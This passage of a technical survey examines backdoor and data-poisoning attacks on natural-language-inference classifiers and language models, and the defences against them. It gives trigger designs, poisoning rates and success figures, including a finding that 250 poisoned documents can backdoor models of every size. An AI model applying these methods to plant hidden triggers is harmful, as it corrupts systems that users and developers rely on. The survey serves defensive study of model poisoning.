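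### A trigger hidden in a sentence's vector

Chan, Tay and colleagues (2020), in *Poison Attacks against Text Datasets with Conditional Adversarially Regularized Autoencoder*, presented what they described as the first successful backdoor attack on NLI. They did not want to insert a fixed word, because it would make many sentences ungrammatical and easy to spot. They used an autoencoder instead, a neural network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers (a vector) and then writes a sentence from the vector. Their system poisons a pair in four steps:

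1. One encoder turns the hypothesis into a vector z with a length of 1, and another turns the premise into a vector of its own.
2. The attacker adds a fixed "signature" δ, also of length 1, to the hypothesis vector and rescales the result: z′ = (z + λδ) / ‖z + λδ‖. The number λ sets the strength of the signature.
3. A decoder writes a new hypothesis from z′ and the premise vector.
4. The attacker changes the pair's label to the target label.

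The system has a separate decoder for each label, and step 3 uses the decoder for the pair's original label. While the autoencoder trains, a classifier learns to predict the label from the vectors, and the hypothesis encoder learns to produce vectors that make those predictions less accurate. The label should then depend on the choice of decoder and not on z, so adding the signature should leave the label unchanged.

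For NLI, Chan and colleagues chose the δ that is farthest from the vectors of hypotheses with the target label. All the vectors have length 1, so ‖z − δ‖² = 2 − 2(z · δ), and the best δ points in the opposite direction to the average of those hypothesis vectors. The resulting trigger is unlike text that normally has the target label.

They poisoned SNLI and MNLI in two ways, turning either entailments into contradictions or contradictions into entailments, and trained three encoder models on each version. The table shows how many development pairs with the trigger received the attacker's label.

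| Dataset and change of label | Poisoned | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, entailment to contradiction | 0% | 54.5% | 54.0% | 47.1% |
| | 5% | 99.3% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| | 10% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| SNLI, contradiction to entailment | 0% | 0.03% | 0.06% | 0.28% |
| | 5% | 98.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| | 10% | 99.4% | 100% | 100% |
| MNLI matched, entailment to contradiction | 0% | 20.8% | 19.5% | 17.8% |
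| | 5% | 99.4% | 99.7% | 99.2% |
| | 10% | 99.5% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| MNLI matched, contradiction to entailment | 0% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| | 5% | 98.9% | 100% | 100% |
| | 10% | 99.4% | 100% | 99.9% |

With 5% or 10% poisoning, the attack succeeded on 98.7% to 100% of the pairs. Results on SNLI's test set and MNLI's mismatched set were nearly the same, and larger versions of the models were no more resistant on MNLI. The poisoned models were about as accurate as clean ones on ordinary development pairs.

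### What the percentages refer to

Chan and colleagues describe the percentage as a share of the pairs with the original label, not of the whole training set. Poisoning 5% of the entailment pairs means altering about 9,200 pairs in SNLI or 6,500 in MNLI, which is 1.7% of the training data in each case. If every worker wrote the same number of pairs, this would require about 125 of SNLI's 2,500 contributors working together, or 19 of MNLI's 387. At these rates, an altered copy of the dataset is a more realistic threat than a dishonest worker.

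The abstract makes the stronger claim that adding 1% poisoned data is enough to steer BERT with a success rate above 80% when the trigger is in the hypothesis. The text reports a 1% result only for Yelp, a collection of business reviews labelled positive or negative, and the NLI tables include no poisoning rate between 0% and 5%. Chan and colleagues also chart a range of rates for MNLI, but only with contradiction as the target label. The paper therefore doesn't support the 1% claim for SNLI or for attacks that aim at entailment. The abstract and conclusion also describe the 1% as a share of all the training data, which would be three times as many pairs as 1% of one label.

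### How much of the effect is due to the poison

The 0% rows come from models trained on clean data, which doesn't contain the trigger. Yet the clean BERT labelled 54.5% of SNLI's triggered entailment pairs as contradictions. The rewriting evidently changed many hypotheses so much that they no longer followed from the premise. For the premise "Two dogs biting another dog in a field," the autoencoder changed "Dogs attacking another dog" to "Dogs pull a dog while another person is running." The premise mentions no person, so "entailment" is no longer correct.

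Poisoning 10% of the entailment pairs therefore raised BERT's rate of "contradiction" answers on SNLI by 45 points, not 99.6. Some of the poisoned training pairs may have had correct labels by accident, because the rewritten hypothesis did contradict the premise.

The attack in the other direction is more convincing. The clean BERT labeled only 0.03% of SNLI's triggered contradiction pairs "entailment", while the poisoned one labeled at least 98.7% that way. Rewriting may have turned some of these contradictions into neutral pairs, but it can't have made many of the hypotheses true, so almost all of the poisoned model's labels were wrong, and the poisoning caused them.

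Many of the rewritten MNLI hypotheses are barely grammatical. One premise describes a man who spends time with a group of older men who call him by nicknames. The new hypothesis begins "The other man of the men for women's wife", and the rest is no clearer. The strength of the signature may be part of the reason. Chan and colleagues set λ to 2, so the signature had twice the length of the original vector. If z is (1, 0) and δ is (0, 1), then z′ is (0.45, 0.89), which is much closer to the signature than to the original vector.

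This also makes it unclear what the models learned to recognise. The autoencoder wrote every poisoned hypothesis and none of the clean ones, so a model could have learned to detect its style. Stronger signatures generally produced higher success rates, which suggests the models also responded to the signature. Testing the models on hypotheses that the autoencoder had rewritten without a signature would separate the two explanations, but Chan and colleagues describe no such test.

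The backdoor is of limited use to an attacker who wants a classifier to accept a particular false claim, because the autoencoder replaces that claim with another sentence.

Chan and colleagues asked people to judge the rewritten text for Yelp but not for NLI. The Yelp attack rewrote positive reviews to mention Asian food or a waitress and relabelled them negative. Five people judged 100 sentences of each kind. They called 61% of the waitress sentences and 29% of the Asian-food sentences natural, compared with 96% of real reviews and 5% of reviews with the words in random order. At least 98% of the rewritten reviews still seemed positive. These ratings are poor evidence that the NLI labels remained correct after rewriting, because a review's sentiment depends only on its own text, whereas an NLI label also depends on a premise that the new hypothesis may no longer match.

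### One quotation mark

Du and colleagues' trigger avoids most of these problems. It is a straight double quotation mark ("), a character rare in MNLI, placed at the start of a sentence. Adding it doesn't change what follows from a premise, so the correct label stays the same. They added the mark to a random 10% of the entailment examples, about 13,000 pairs or 3.3% of the training set, and changed no labels.

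The model was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. It was tested on MNLI's Hard set, the pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong. With the mark in front of every hypothesis, its accuracy was 100% on entailment pairs and 0% on neutral and contradiction pairs.

The trigger could override even a strong clue to another label. In one example, the premise says that a factual record provided important context for a legal question, and the hypothesis is "the record gave no context regarding the legal question." The poisoned model assigned almost all the probability to "contradiction", but with the quotation mark in front, it gave "entailment" a probability of 97%.

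The experiment tested only one poisoning rate, so it doesn't show how few examples would have been enough. The classifier also had an extra recurrent layer on top of DistilBERT, so a standard model might not have reached exactly 0%. Du and colleagues think this layer makes models rely more on shortcuts, because their BERT with the same layer did worse on HANS than ordinary BERT models in earlier work.

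### Why models learn planted triggers and accidental artifacts alike

To compare the quotation mark with the shortcuts already in MNLI, Du and colleagues used local mutual information (LMI):

LMI(word, label) = p(word, label) × log [ p(label | word) / p(label) ]

The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information that Gururangan and colleagues used to find words that give away the label. LMI multiplies it by how often the word and label occur together, so a word must be both common and predictive to score highly. A word that appears five times, always with the same label, scores close to zero.

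A model's first steps in training depend on much the same two quantities. Take a simple classifier that has one weight for each combination of word and label, and that starts by giving every label a probability of one third. Averaged over the training set, its first update to a weight is proportional to

p(word) × [ p(label | word) − 1/3 ]

The table compares the planted mark with a real artifact and an invented common word. To keep the arithmetic simple, it gives probabilities as shares of hypotheses, whereas Du and colleagues counted words.

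| Feature | Share of hypotheses that contain it | Share of those with its main label | LMI | First update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted quotation mark in MNLI | 3.3% | 100% entailment | 0.037 | 0.022 |
| "Nobody is" in SNLI | 0.3% | 100% contradiction | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Invented common word | 10% | 40% | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Neither formula depends on where a pattern came from. Training strengthens the link between "nobody" and contradiction, which crowd workers created by habit, in the same way as the planted link between a quotation mark and entailment. The planted link is about ten times stronger on both measures because an attacker can choose a frequent trigger that never appears with another label. "Nobody" already works well as a trigger in models trained on clean data, so it isn't surprising that the quotation mark works better.

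BERT is much more complicated than a classifier with one weight per word, so Du and colleagues also estimated which words contributed most to its answers. For 25.3% of MNLI's training examples, the most influential word was in the top 5% of the LMI ranking. They take this as a sign that BERT relies more on such words. But the top 5% is largely punctuation and words like "the" and "not", which make up much of any text. A randomly chosen word might be in the top 5% just as often, and they don't report how often that happens. The quotation mark experiment is better evidence, because they controlled how often the mark appeared and with which label.

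Other researchers treat planted triggers and accidental shortcuts together. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes a trigger as a feature that an attacker adds to create a false correlation, and suggests that methods for finding backdoors may also find accidental shortcuts. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied "natural backdoors" in language models for program code. These backdoors form in models trained on clean data, and bias in that data was one cause. They were weaker than planted backdoors but harder to detect, because the models processed inputs with natural triggers more like ordinary inputs.

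The likeness is only partial in NLI. A model that responds to "nobody" is sometimes right, because the word changes the meaning of many sentences, but the quotation mark carries no information about the premise or the hypothesis.

### Less visible poison

Both NLI attacks leave obvious traces. A reader would find many of the autoencoder's sentences awkward, and counting punctuation marks would reveal 13,000 hypotheses that open with a quotation mark. Researchers have designed attacks that are harder to notice, but tested them on other tasks.

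Poisoned examples are harder to spot when they keep their correct labels, because a person checking them finds no labelling errors. But the model can usually learn such examples from their ordinary content, so it relies less on the trigger. Gupta (2023), in *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems*, reports that these attacks can need ten times as many poisoned examples as attacks that change labels. Gupta's method edits the examples adversarially first, and can succeed with as little as a fifth of the poisoned examples that other correctly labelled attacks need.

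Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, add the trigger to examples that a model already misclassifies or classifies with low confidence. They tested this on film reviews and hate speech. In NLI, the Hard pairs would be an obvious place to look for such examples.

BITE, an attack by Gupta, Yan and Ren (2022), uses many common words as triggers instead of one rare one. It measures how strongly a word is tied to the target label with a z-score:

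z = [ p(target | word) − p₀ ] / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

Here p₀ is the target label's share of all training examples, and n is the number of examples that contain the word. Suppose half of all reviews are positive and "just" appears in 50 positive and 50 negative ones, so its z-score is 0. If the attacker inserts "just" into 60 more positive reviews, 110 of the 160 reviews with it are positive, and its z-score rises to 4.7.

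BITE finds the word whose z-score it can raise most, uses a language model to fit that word naturally into positive reviews, and repeats the process with new words. To attack a negative review later, it inserts as many of these trigger words as will fit. For example, it changes "I don't like this movie" to "I just really don't like this film." With 1% of the training data poisoned, BITE succeeded on 62.8% of attacked film reviews, 79.1% of hate-speech posts and 47.6% of tweets labelled by emotion. Its success rate on film reviews was twice that of the better of two earlier attacks. That rate fell to 32.3% when the attacker could see only the part of the training set being poisoned.

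SNLI might suit BITE well, because many of its words already correlate with one label. By the same formula, "nobody is" has a z-score of about 60 in clean SNLI data, compared with about 160 for the planted quotation mark in MNLI. A search for poison based on high z-scores, as *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (2023) uses, will therefore also find phrases that reflect the crowd workers' habits.

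Small edits are more likely to change the correct label in NLI than in reviews. "There are animals outdoors" follows from a caption about two dogs in a field, but "There are just animals outdoors" does not, since there may be people there too. Gupta, Yan and Ren acknowledge that they did not test BITE on sentence pairs.

Triggers can also differ from one input to the next. *Backdoor Attacks with Input-unique Triggers in NLP* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes NURA, an attack in which GPT-2 writes a sentence to follow each text, and that sentence becomes the trigger for that text alone. The training data also includes texts followed by sentences written for other texts, and these texts keep their correct labels. NURA succeeded on about 94% of attacked examples in three datasets covering news topics, film reviews and offensive language. When a text had another text's trigger, the victim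 model still gave the correct label 82% to 91% of the time. But Zhou and colleagues trained the trigger generator together with the victim model, which requires more access than supplying poisoned data. Without that joint training, success rates were between 87% and 90%. An extra sentence would be a poor trigger for NLI because it usually adds a claim that the premise doesn't support.

The least visible design has no trigger. In *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2021) choose one test example in advance. They then create training examples that the model represents in nearly the same way as the test example, but whose correct label is different. After training, the model gives the test example that label. An attacker would need to know the exact sentence pair before the victim trains the model, and would control the answer to that pair only.

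| Attack | Trigger | Labels of poisoned examples | Success on NLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | A direction in the hypothesis vector | Changed | 98.7–100%, with 5–10% of one label poisoned |
| Quotation mark | One character | Correct | 100% on MNLI's Hard set, with 10% of one label poisoned |
| BITE | Many common words | Correct | Not tested |
| NURA | A new sentence for each text | Changed | Not tested |
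| Triggerless | None | Correct | Not tested |

### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

The NLI attacks used thousands of poisoned pairs. Work on large language models suggests that far fewer examples may be enough, and that adding clean data may not protect the model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then hundreds of random tokens, to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

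The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data for the 13-billion-parameter models. Souly and colleagues conclude that the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data.

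They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to how researchers train NLI classifiers. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

If 250 pairs were enough for NLI, a dishonest crowd worker would be a much more realistic threat. The average contributor wrote about 370 contradictions for MNLI and 76 for SNLI, so one average MNLI worker or four SNLI workers could supply them. But Souly and colleagues did not test any NLI dataset, and the number may not carry over. Their documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and a language model learns from predicting every token, including several hundred random ones after the trigger, while an NLI pair gives a classifier only one label. They also did not test whether backdoors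 from the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a language model into an assistant, and extra training on clean text gradually weakened one of their backdoors.

Clean data can even make poisoned data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy of the model trained on them alone never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 clean lists, which the original model had written for other users without the instruction, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Without the clean lists, training on 20 times as many poisoned lists raised the rate to 4% at most.

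Clarke and colleagues suggest that the poisoned data alone are ambiguous. Every example contains both the task, continuing a list of numbers, and the name Michael, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. Clean lists for other users show that it isn't the task. A simple regression model gives the strength of the backdoor as

L = 1 / [ 1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c) ]

In this formula, n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the two tasks are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is to train a model to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises the strength to 0.76, but adding unrelated clean examples leaves it at 0.03. The formula doesn't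 explain why one of the language models learned the behaviour from about 50,000 poisoned examples without any clean ones.

Their experiment most like NLI used a small classifier for handwritten digits. They added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them 7. The training data also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. When test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 had the patch, the classifier labelled only 9.8% of them 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 to the training data raised this to 60.5%, so the clean data helped the backdoor spread to digits that the attacker hadn't poisoned. The classifier almost always labelled patched test images of 0 to 4 as 7, with or without those clean images.

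An NLI training set would contain many clean examples of the same task, so poisoning one label might well affect the others. Du and colleagues' result fits this idea. They put the quotation mark only on entailment examples, and it then changed the answers on neutral and contradiction pairs. But they did not vary the amount of clean data, and Clarke and colleagues ran no NLI experiment, so it is unknown whether clean pairs strengthen a backdoor in a model trained on SNLI or MNLI.

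### Whether anyone has poisoned SNLI or MNLI

No one is known to have poisoned SNLI or MNLI outside an experiment. The dishonest crowd worker that Chan and colleagues describe is hypothetical. The real cases in Omar's survey are Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that repeated abuse it had received from Twitter users in 2016, and a 2021 attack on the text behind Google's translation system.

Researchers have searched both datasets for words that predict a label, and would probably have noticed a trigger planted in thousands of pairs. They could have missed a smaller attack. Because Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count, a word planted in 250 contradictions and nowhere else would have had a contradiction share of only 64%. It would have ranked below "cat", an ordinary artifact, and might not have made the published list.

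## Defences and what they cost

Most defences change how researchers train a model, and most make the model slightly worse on ordinary pairs. On SNLI, for example, training a simple model to provably resist certain word swaps raised its accuracy under attack from 40.5% to 75.0%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary pairs from 83% to 79%.

### Proving the answer for every allowed swap

The obvious defence against word swaps is to add some swapped hypotheses to the training data, but there are far too many to cover. If each word of an eight-word hypothesis has eight substitutes, an attacker can choose from 9⁸, or about 43 million, versions. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, considered making the model treat each word and its substitutes as a single word. This fails because the substitutes have substitutes of their own, so 19,122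 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary would end up in one group that includes "good", "bad" and "terrible".

They instead used interval bound propagation, which checks all the versions at once by working with ranges of numbers:

1. For each word in the hypothesis, take the vectors of the word and its allowed substitutes, and record the lowest and highest value of each coordinate. These ranges form a box that contains all the vectors.
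2. Calculate the range of values that each layer of the model could produce from any point in the box, up to the final scores for the three labels.
3. If the correct label wins even in the worst case, the pair gets a certificate.

Suppose word vectors have two coordinates, a and b, and a model's margin is the correct label's score minus the highest score among the other labels. The table compares two models with different margins.

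| Point in the box | a | b | Model 1's margin, 2a − 3b | Model 2's margin, 2a − 5b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| child | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| kid | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| youngster | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Worst corner | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

Both models are right for all three words, but only Model 1 gets a certificate. Model 2 doesn't get one because it is wrong at a corner of the box where there is no word. A missing certificate therefore doesn't prove that an attack exists.

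Ordinary models almost never get certificates, so Jia and colleagues trained models to earn them. Their training minimises

(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper limit on the loss over the whole box

where κ sets how much the worst case counts. Training starts with very small boxes and gradually widens them, and takes two to four times as long as usual.

The experiments used a bag-of-words model, which adds up the word vectors of each sentence, and a version of the attention model DAM. Both were attacked with the genetic search by Alzantot and colleagues.

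| Training on SNLI | Model | Accuracy after the attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Bag of words | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| | DAM | 40.3% | 1.4% |
| Four random swapped copies of each example added | Bag of words | 68.5% | 7.7% |
| | DAM | 70.8% | 1.4% |
| Certified | Bag of words | 75.0% | 72.7% |
| | DAM | 73.7% | 72.4% |

Accuracy against the best possible attack lies between the last two columns. The gap is only 2.3 points for the certified bag-of-words model, but 69 points for DAM trained on random swaps, so a better attack might lower DAM's accuracy much further. Still, random swaps achieved most of the measured gain. Certified training had a much larger advantage on film reviews, which are longer than hypotheses and have many more possible versions. There it reached 75.0% after the attack, compared with 35.2% for random swaps.

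Each certificate applies to one test pair and covers every combination of word swaps from a fixed list. The list came from Alzantot and colleagues' eight nearest words for each original word, filtered with a language model to remove substitutes that fit the sentence badly. The certificates don't cover changes to the premise, added words such as "nobody", misspellings or substitutes from outside the list.

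A certificate also doesn't show that the original label is still correct after a swap. If the list allowed "girl" as a substitute for "kid", a certified model would have to give both versions the same label, even when the swap turns an entailment into a neutral pair. Morris and colleagues' human ratings suggest that such lists contain many words readers wouldn't accept as synonyms.

The method also works badly on large models, because the ranges widen at every layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that they become too wide to be useful for BERT. An ordinary BERT scores about 90% on SNLI, so using a certified bag-of-words model instead lowers accuracy by about 11 points. Certified training accounts for four of those points. The paper's own method certified 76.5% of film reviews and 90.6% of business reviews, but those results are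 for sentiment classification, not inference.

### Training on blends of synonyms

*Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a method, DNE, that works on BERT but lacks the guarantee. DNE replaces each word's vector with a random weighted average of the vectors of the word and its substitutes. In the example above, 70% "child", 20% "kid" and 10% "youngster" gives the vector (0.98, 0.27). This average always lies between the vectors of real words, so the model doesn't have to be right at the empty corner of the box.

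DNE draws the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random positive numbers that add up to 1. During training it also includes the substitutes' own substitutes, with less weight, and uses the gradient to search for the blends that raise the model's error most. To classify a new pair, the trained model averages its predictions over several random blends.

Zhou and colleagues compared DNE with three other defences: certified training; adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data; and a method that randomly swaps words during both training and use. They attacked 1,000 SNLI pairs with the genetic search and with PWWS, which replaces words one at a time, much as TextFooler does.

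| Model and training | Ordinary pairs | PWWS | Genetic attack, with language-model filter | Genetic attack, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM, ordinary | 81.9% | 20.5% | 39.2% | 6.7% |
| DAM, adversarial | 81.9% | 71.7% | 73.8% | 65.2% |
| DAM, certified | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.7% | 70.5% |
| DAM, DNE | 80.2% | 77.4% | 76.7% | 74.6% |
| BERT, ordinary | 90.5% | 42.6% | 56.7% | 19.9% |
| BERT, adversarial | 89.4% | 68.2% | 79.0% | 58.2% |
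| BERT, random swaps | 89.9% | 72.7% | 42.7% | 27.0% |
| BERT, DNE | 89.3% | 71.7% | 80.0% | 61.6% |

DNE lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary pairs by 1.2 points and raised it under the strongest attack by almost 42 points. Adversarial training achieved most of that gain, coming within 3.5 points of DNE under every attack on BERT. DNE's lead was larger on DAM.

A defence needs testing against more than one attack. Random swaps gave BERT the best score under PWWS, but under the filtered genetic attack BERT scored 14 points lower with them than with no defence.

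Averaging makes DNE slower to use because each answer takes one run of the model per blend, and Zhou and colleagues used 16 blends in their film-review experiments. Removing the averaging lowered accuracy on reviews by 9.4 points under the unfiltered genetic attack. Three other parts of the method contributed more. Accuracy fell by 45 points without the substitutes' substitutes, by 34.6 without the gradient search, and by 12.8 when training adjusted only the original word's vector instead of adjusting it together with its substitutes' vectors.

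DNE trains on the same kind of word list that the genetic attack uses, so these results don't show how well it would resist TextFooler, which allows up to 50 substitutes per word, or BERT-Attack, which has no fixed list. The last column gives results without the language-model filter, which removes about 65% of the possible substitutes because they fit the sentence badly. Without the filter, more of the edits probably change the correct label, and a model that keeps its original answer on those pairs is wrongly scored as correct.

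### Discounting what the hypothesis gives away

Resisting synonyms does nothing about a model's habit of linking "nobody" to contradiction. One way to weaken such habits is to train the main model together with a hypothesis-only model, and to multiply their probabilities. This is called a product of experts. In the version that Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *From Shortcuts to Triggers*, adapted for backdoors, the combined probability of label k is

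p̂(k) = p(k) × b(k)^β / sum over all labels j of [ p(j) × b(j)^β ]

where p comes from the main model, b comes from the weaker model and β sets how much the weaker model counts. Training raises the combined probability of the correct label. After training, the researchers discard the weaker model and use the main one alone.

The main model produces a score s for each label and turns the scores into probabilities. In ordinary training, the gradient of the loss with respect to the correct label's score is p(correct) − 1. With a product of experts, it is

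p̂(correct) − 1

so the push on the main model depends on what the two models predict together. If the weaker model already makes the correct label nearly certain, there is little left for the main model to learn from that pair.

Suppose the hypothesis is "Nobody is outdoors" and β is 1. The main model gives entailment 50%, neutral 30% and contradiction 20%, while a hypothesis-only model gives them 2%, 3% and 95%. Multiplying the two probabilities for each label gives 0.010, 0.009 and 0.190, which add up to 0.209. The combined probability of contradiction is 0.190 / 0.209, or 91%.

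| Hypothesis-only model (entailment / neutral / contradiction) | Correct label | Combined probability of the correct label | Push in ordinary training | Push with product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No idea (33% / 33% / 33%) | Contradiction | 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Confident and right (2% / 3% / 95%) | Contradiction | 91% | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| Confident and wrong (2% / 3% / 95%) | Entailment | 5% | 0.50 | 0.95 |

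When "nobody" alone predicts the correct label, the push on the main model is about a ninth of its usual size. When the word suggests the wrong label, as it would if the premise described an empty street, the push nearly doubles. Lowering β weakens the discount, and with β at 0.5 the push in the second row is 0.39.

This keeps every pair in the training set, unlike deleting the Easy examples. But it also discounts what the model could usefully learn from pairs that contain a giveaway word, and those words help on SNLI's own test set. The measured benefit for NLI is modest. In Stacey and colleagues' tests of DeBERTa-large, the whole average gain came from one test set on which every answer is entailment.

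Using a hypothesis-only model to down-weight training pairs reduces the influence only of clues found in the hypothesis. It can't detect word overlap between the premise and hypothesis, for example. If overlap predicts the right label in most of the pairs that keep their weight, it will influence the main model more than before. Removing one bias could therefore increase the model's reliance on another. This is a prediction from how the method works, and testing it would require measuring reliance on both clues before and after down-weighting.

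### Rewarding what the premise adds

Belinkov and colleagues started from a different question: given the hypothesis and the label, how well can a model predict the premise? A clue in the hypothesis is no help with that. By Bayes' rule,

log p(premise | label, hypothesis) = log p(label | premise, hypothesis) − log p(label | hypothesis) + log p(premise | hypothesis)

They treated the last term as a constant, which leaves the difference between the first two. In their artificial dataset, a letter c at the end of the hypothesis reveals the label. Both probabilities are then 1, so the difference is log 1 − log 1 = 0, and the model gets no credit for its correct answer. Without the c, the hypothesis leaves two equally likely labels. For a model that uses the premise correctly, the difference is then log 1 − log 0.5 = 0.69.

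Two training methods aim to stop a model from predicting the label from the hypothesis alone. The first adds a hypothesis-only classifier that shares the main model's hypothesis encoder, which turns the sentence into a vector. The classifier learns to predict the label from that vector, while the encoder learns to produce vectors that make the prediction fail. The second pairs some hypotheses with random premises, keeps the old labels and trains the encoder to make those labels hard to predict. With strong enough settings, both methods raised accuracy on an artificial test set from 50% to 100%.

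On real data, Belinkov and colleagues trained the older model InferSent on SNLI and tested it on 12 other test sets.

| | Hypothesis-only classifier | Random premises |
|---|---|---|
| Test sets on which the method helped | 9 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Largest gain | 6.5 points | 31.1 points |
| MNLI, matched / mismatched | +1.4 / +1.7 points | −2.1 / −3.9 points |
| SNLI's Hard pairs | −1.8 points | −12.4 points |
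| Average change on SNLI | −1.1 points | −11.2 points |

The classifier reduces accuracy only slightly, but it does little for MNLI, probably because MNLI shares many of SNLI's clues. A hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI beat the most-common-label baseline by about 10 points on MNLI but fell below it on the other datasets tested. Training with random premises is much riskier. The settings that raised accuracy by 17 points on one small dataset lowered it by almost 50 points on SNLI.

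These gains are also somewhat optimistic, because Belinkov and colleagues chose the settings separately for each test set, using labelled development examples from the same source. Someone who doesn't know what data the model will be used on can't do that.

The losses on the Hard pairs are surprising, because a hypothesis-only model gets all of those pairs wrong and a model that ignores the giveaway words should do better on them. Belinkov and colleagues suggest that the Hard set still contains biases. The training may also have removed useful information about the hypothesis along with the clues.

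### Trapping a planted trigger

A backdoor is a planted shortcut, so a product of experts might remove it too. Liu and colleagues test this idea with Denoised Product of Experts (DPoE). The defender doesn't know the trigger and so can't build a model that looks only for it. Instead, DPoE uses a small model made from the first few layers of BERT, on the assumption that a trigger is easier to learn than the real task. The small model learns the trigger and predicts the labels of poisoned examples with high confidence, which reduces their influence on the main model.

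Poisoned examples usually also have wrong labels, which ordinary giveaway words don't. If the small model misses one of these examples, the main model receives a strong push toward the wrong answer. DPoE adds one of four methods for coping with bad labels:

- R-Drop runs each example through the model twice, switching off different random parts of the network, and penalises differences between the two predictions.
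- Label smoothing trains toward a less certain target. With three labels, it might aim for 93% on the given label and about 3% on each of the others.
- Symmetric cross-entropy adds a second loss that treats the model's own prediction as the target.
- Re-weighting gives less weight to examples that the small model predicts with high confidence.

The defender also has to choose β without any data known to be clean. DPoE does this using two groups of training examples. In the first group, which is probably poisoned, the small model gives the label a very high probability and the main model gives it a low one. In the second, which is probably clean, the pattern is reversed. A good β makes the main model's predictions differ from the labels in the first group and match them in the second.

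An older alternative, Backdoor Keyword Identification (BKI), filters the training data. It scores how much each word affects the model's predictions, treats words with suspiciously high scores as triggers, and discards the examples that contain them.

Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Trap*, proposed a third approach, which they call a honeypot. It attaches a small classifier to the first layer of the language model and trains it with a loss that favours easy examples:

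L = (1 − f^q) / q

Here f is the probability that the honeypot classifier gives to the example's label, and q is 0.5. The gradient is the usual one multiplied by f^q, so an example with f = 0.81 gets a weight of 0.9 and one with f = 0.04 gets a weight of 0.2. The honeypot quickly learns the trigger but very little of the task. For each example, the defence then divides the honeypot's loss by the main model's recent average loss, and ignores the example if the ratio is below 0.1. If the main model's average is 0.5, a poisoned example with a honeypot loss of 0.02 has a ratio of 0.04 and is ignored, while a clean example with a honeypot loss of 0.69 has a ratio of 1.4 and is kept.

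The table shows attack success rates against BERT on SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences. The attackers used rare words, a fixed sentence or a fixed grammatical pattern as the trigger.

| Defence | Words | Sentence | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.8% | 99.8% | 95.8% |
| BKI | 13.9% | 99.9% | 94.4% |
| Product of experts alone | 10.0% | 18.2% | 29.1% |
| DPoE with R-Drop | 6.1% | 12.6% | 23.0% |
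| Honeypot | 10.9% | 8.0% | 29.0% |
| Clean training data, for comparison | 11.2% | 21.9% | 25.2% |

Even a model trained on clean data gives the attacker's label some of the time, because it makes ordinary mistakes and the trigger can change the text's meaning. DPoE and the honeypot reduce the attack's success rate to about that of a clean model. Tang and colleagues tested the honeypot in their own experiment, with different triggers, so small differences between the two defences' results mean little.

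BKI stopped the word triggers but not the others, as one would expect from a search for suspicious words. Even against word triggers, its success depends on the set-up. In Tang and colleagues' test with RoBERTa, the trigger "bb" still worked 86.4% of the time after BKI had filtered the film reviews.

Most of the defences reduced ordinary accuracy only slightly. Across three types of attack on film reviews, DPoE with R-Drop scored between 88.9% and 91.5% and the honeypot between 86.2% and 91.0%, compared with 91.2% for the model trained on clean data. The product of experts alone lost more accuracy on news topics, scoring 89.8% with the word trigger, compared with 94.5% for clean training. Adding R-Drop raised this to 94.9%. None of the four methods for handling wrong labels was best in every case.

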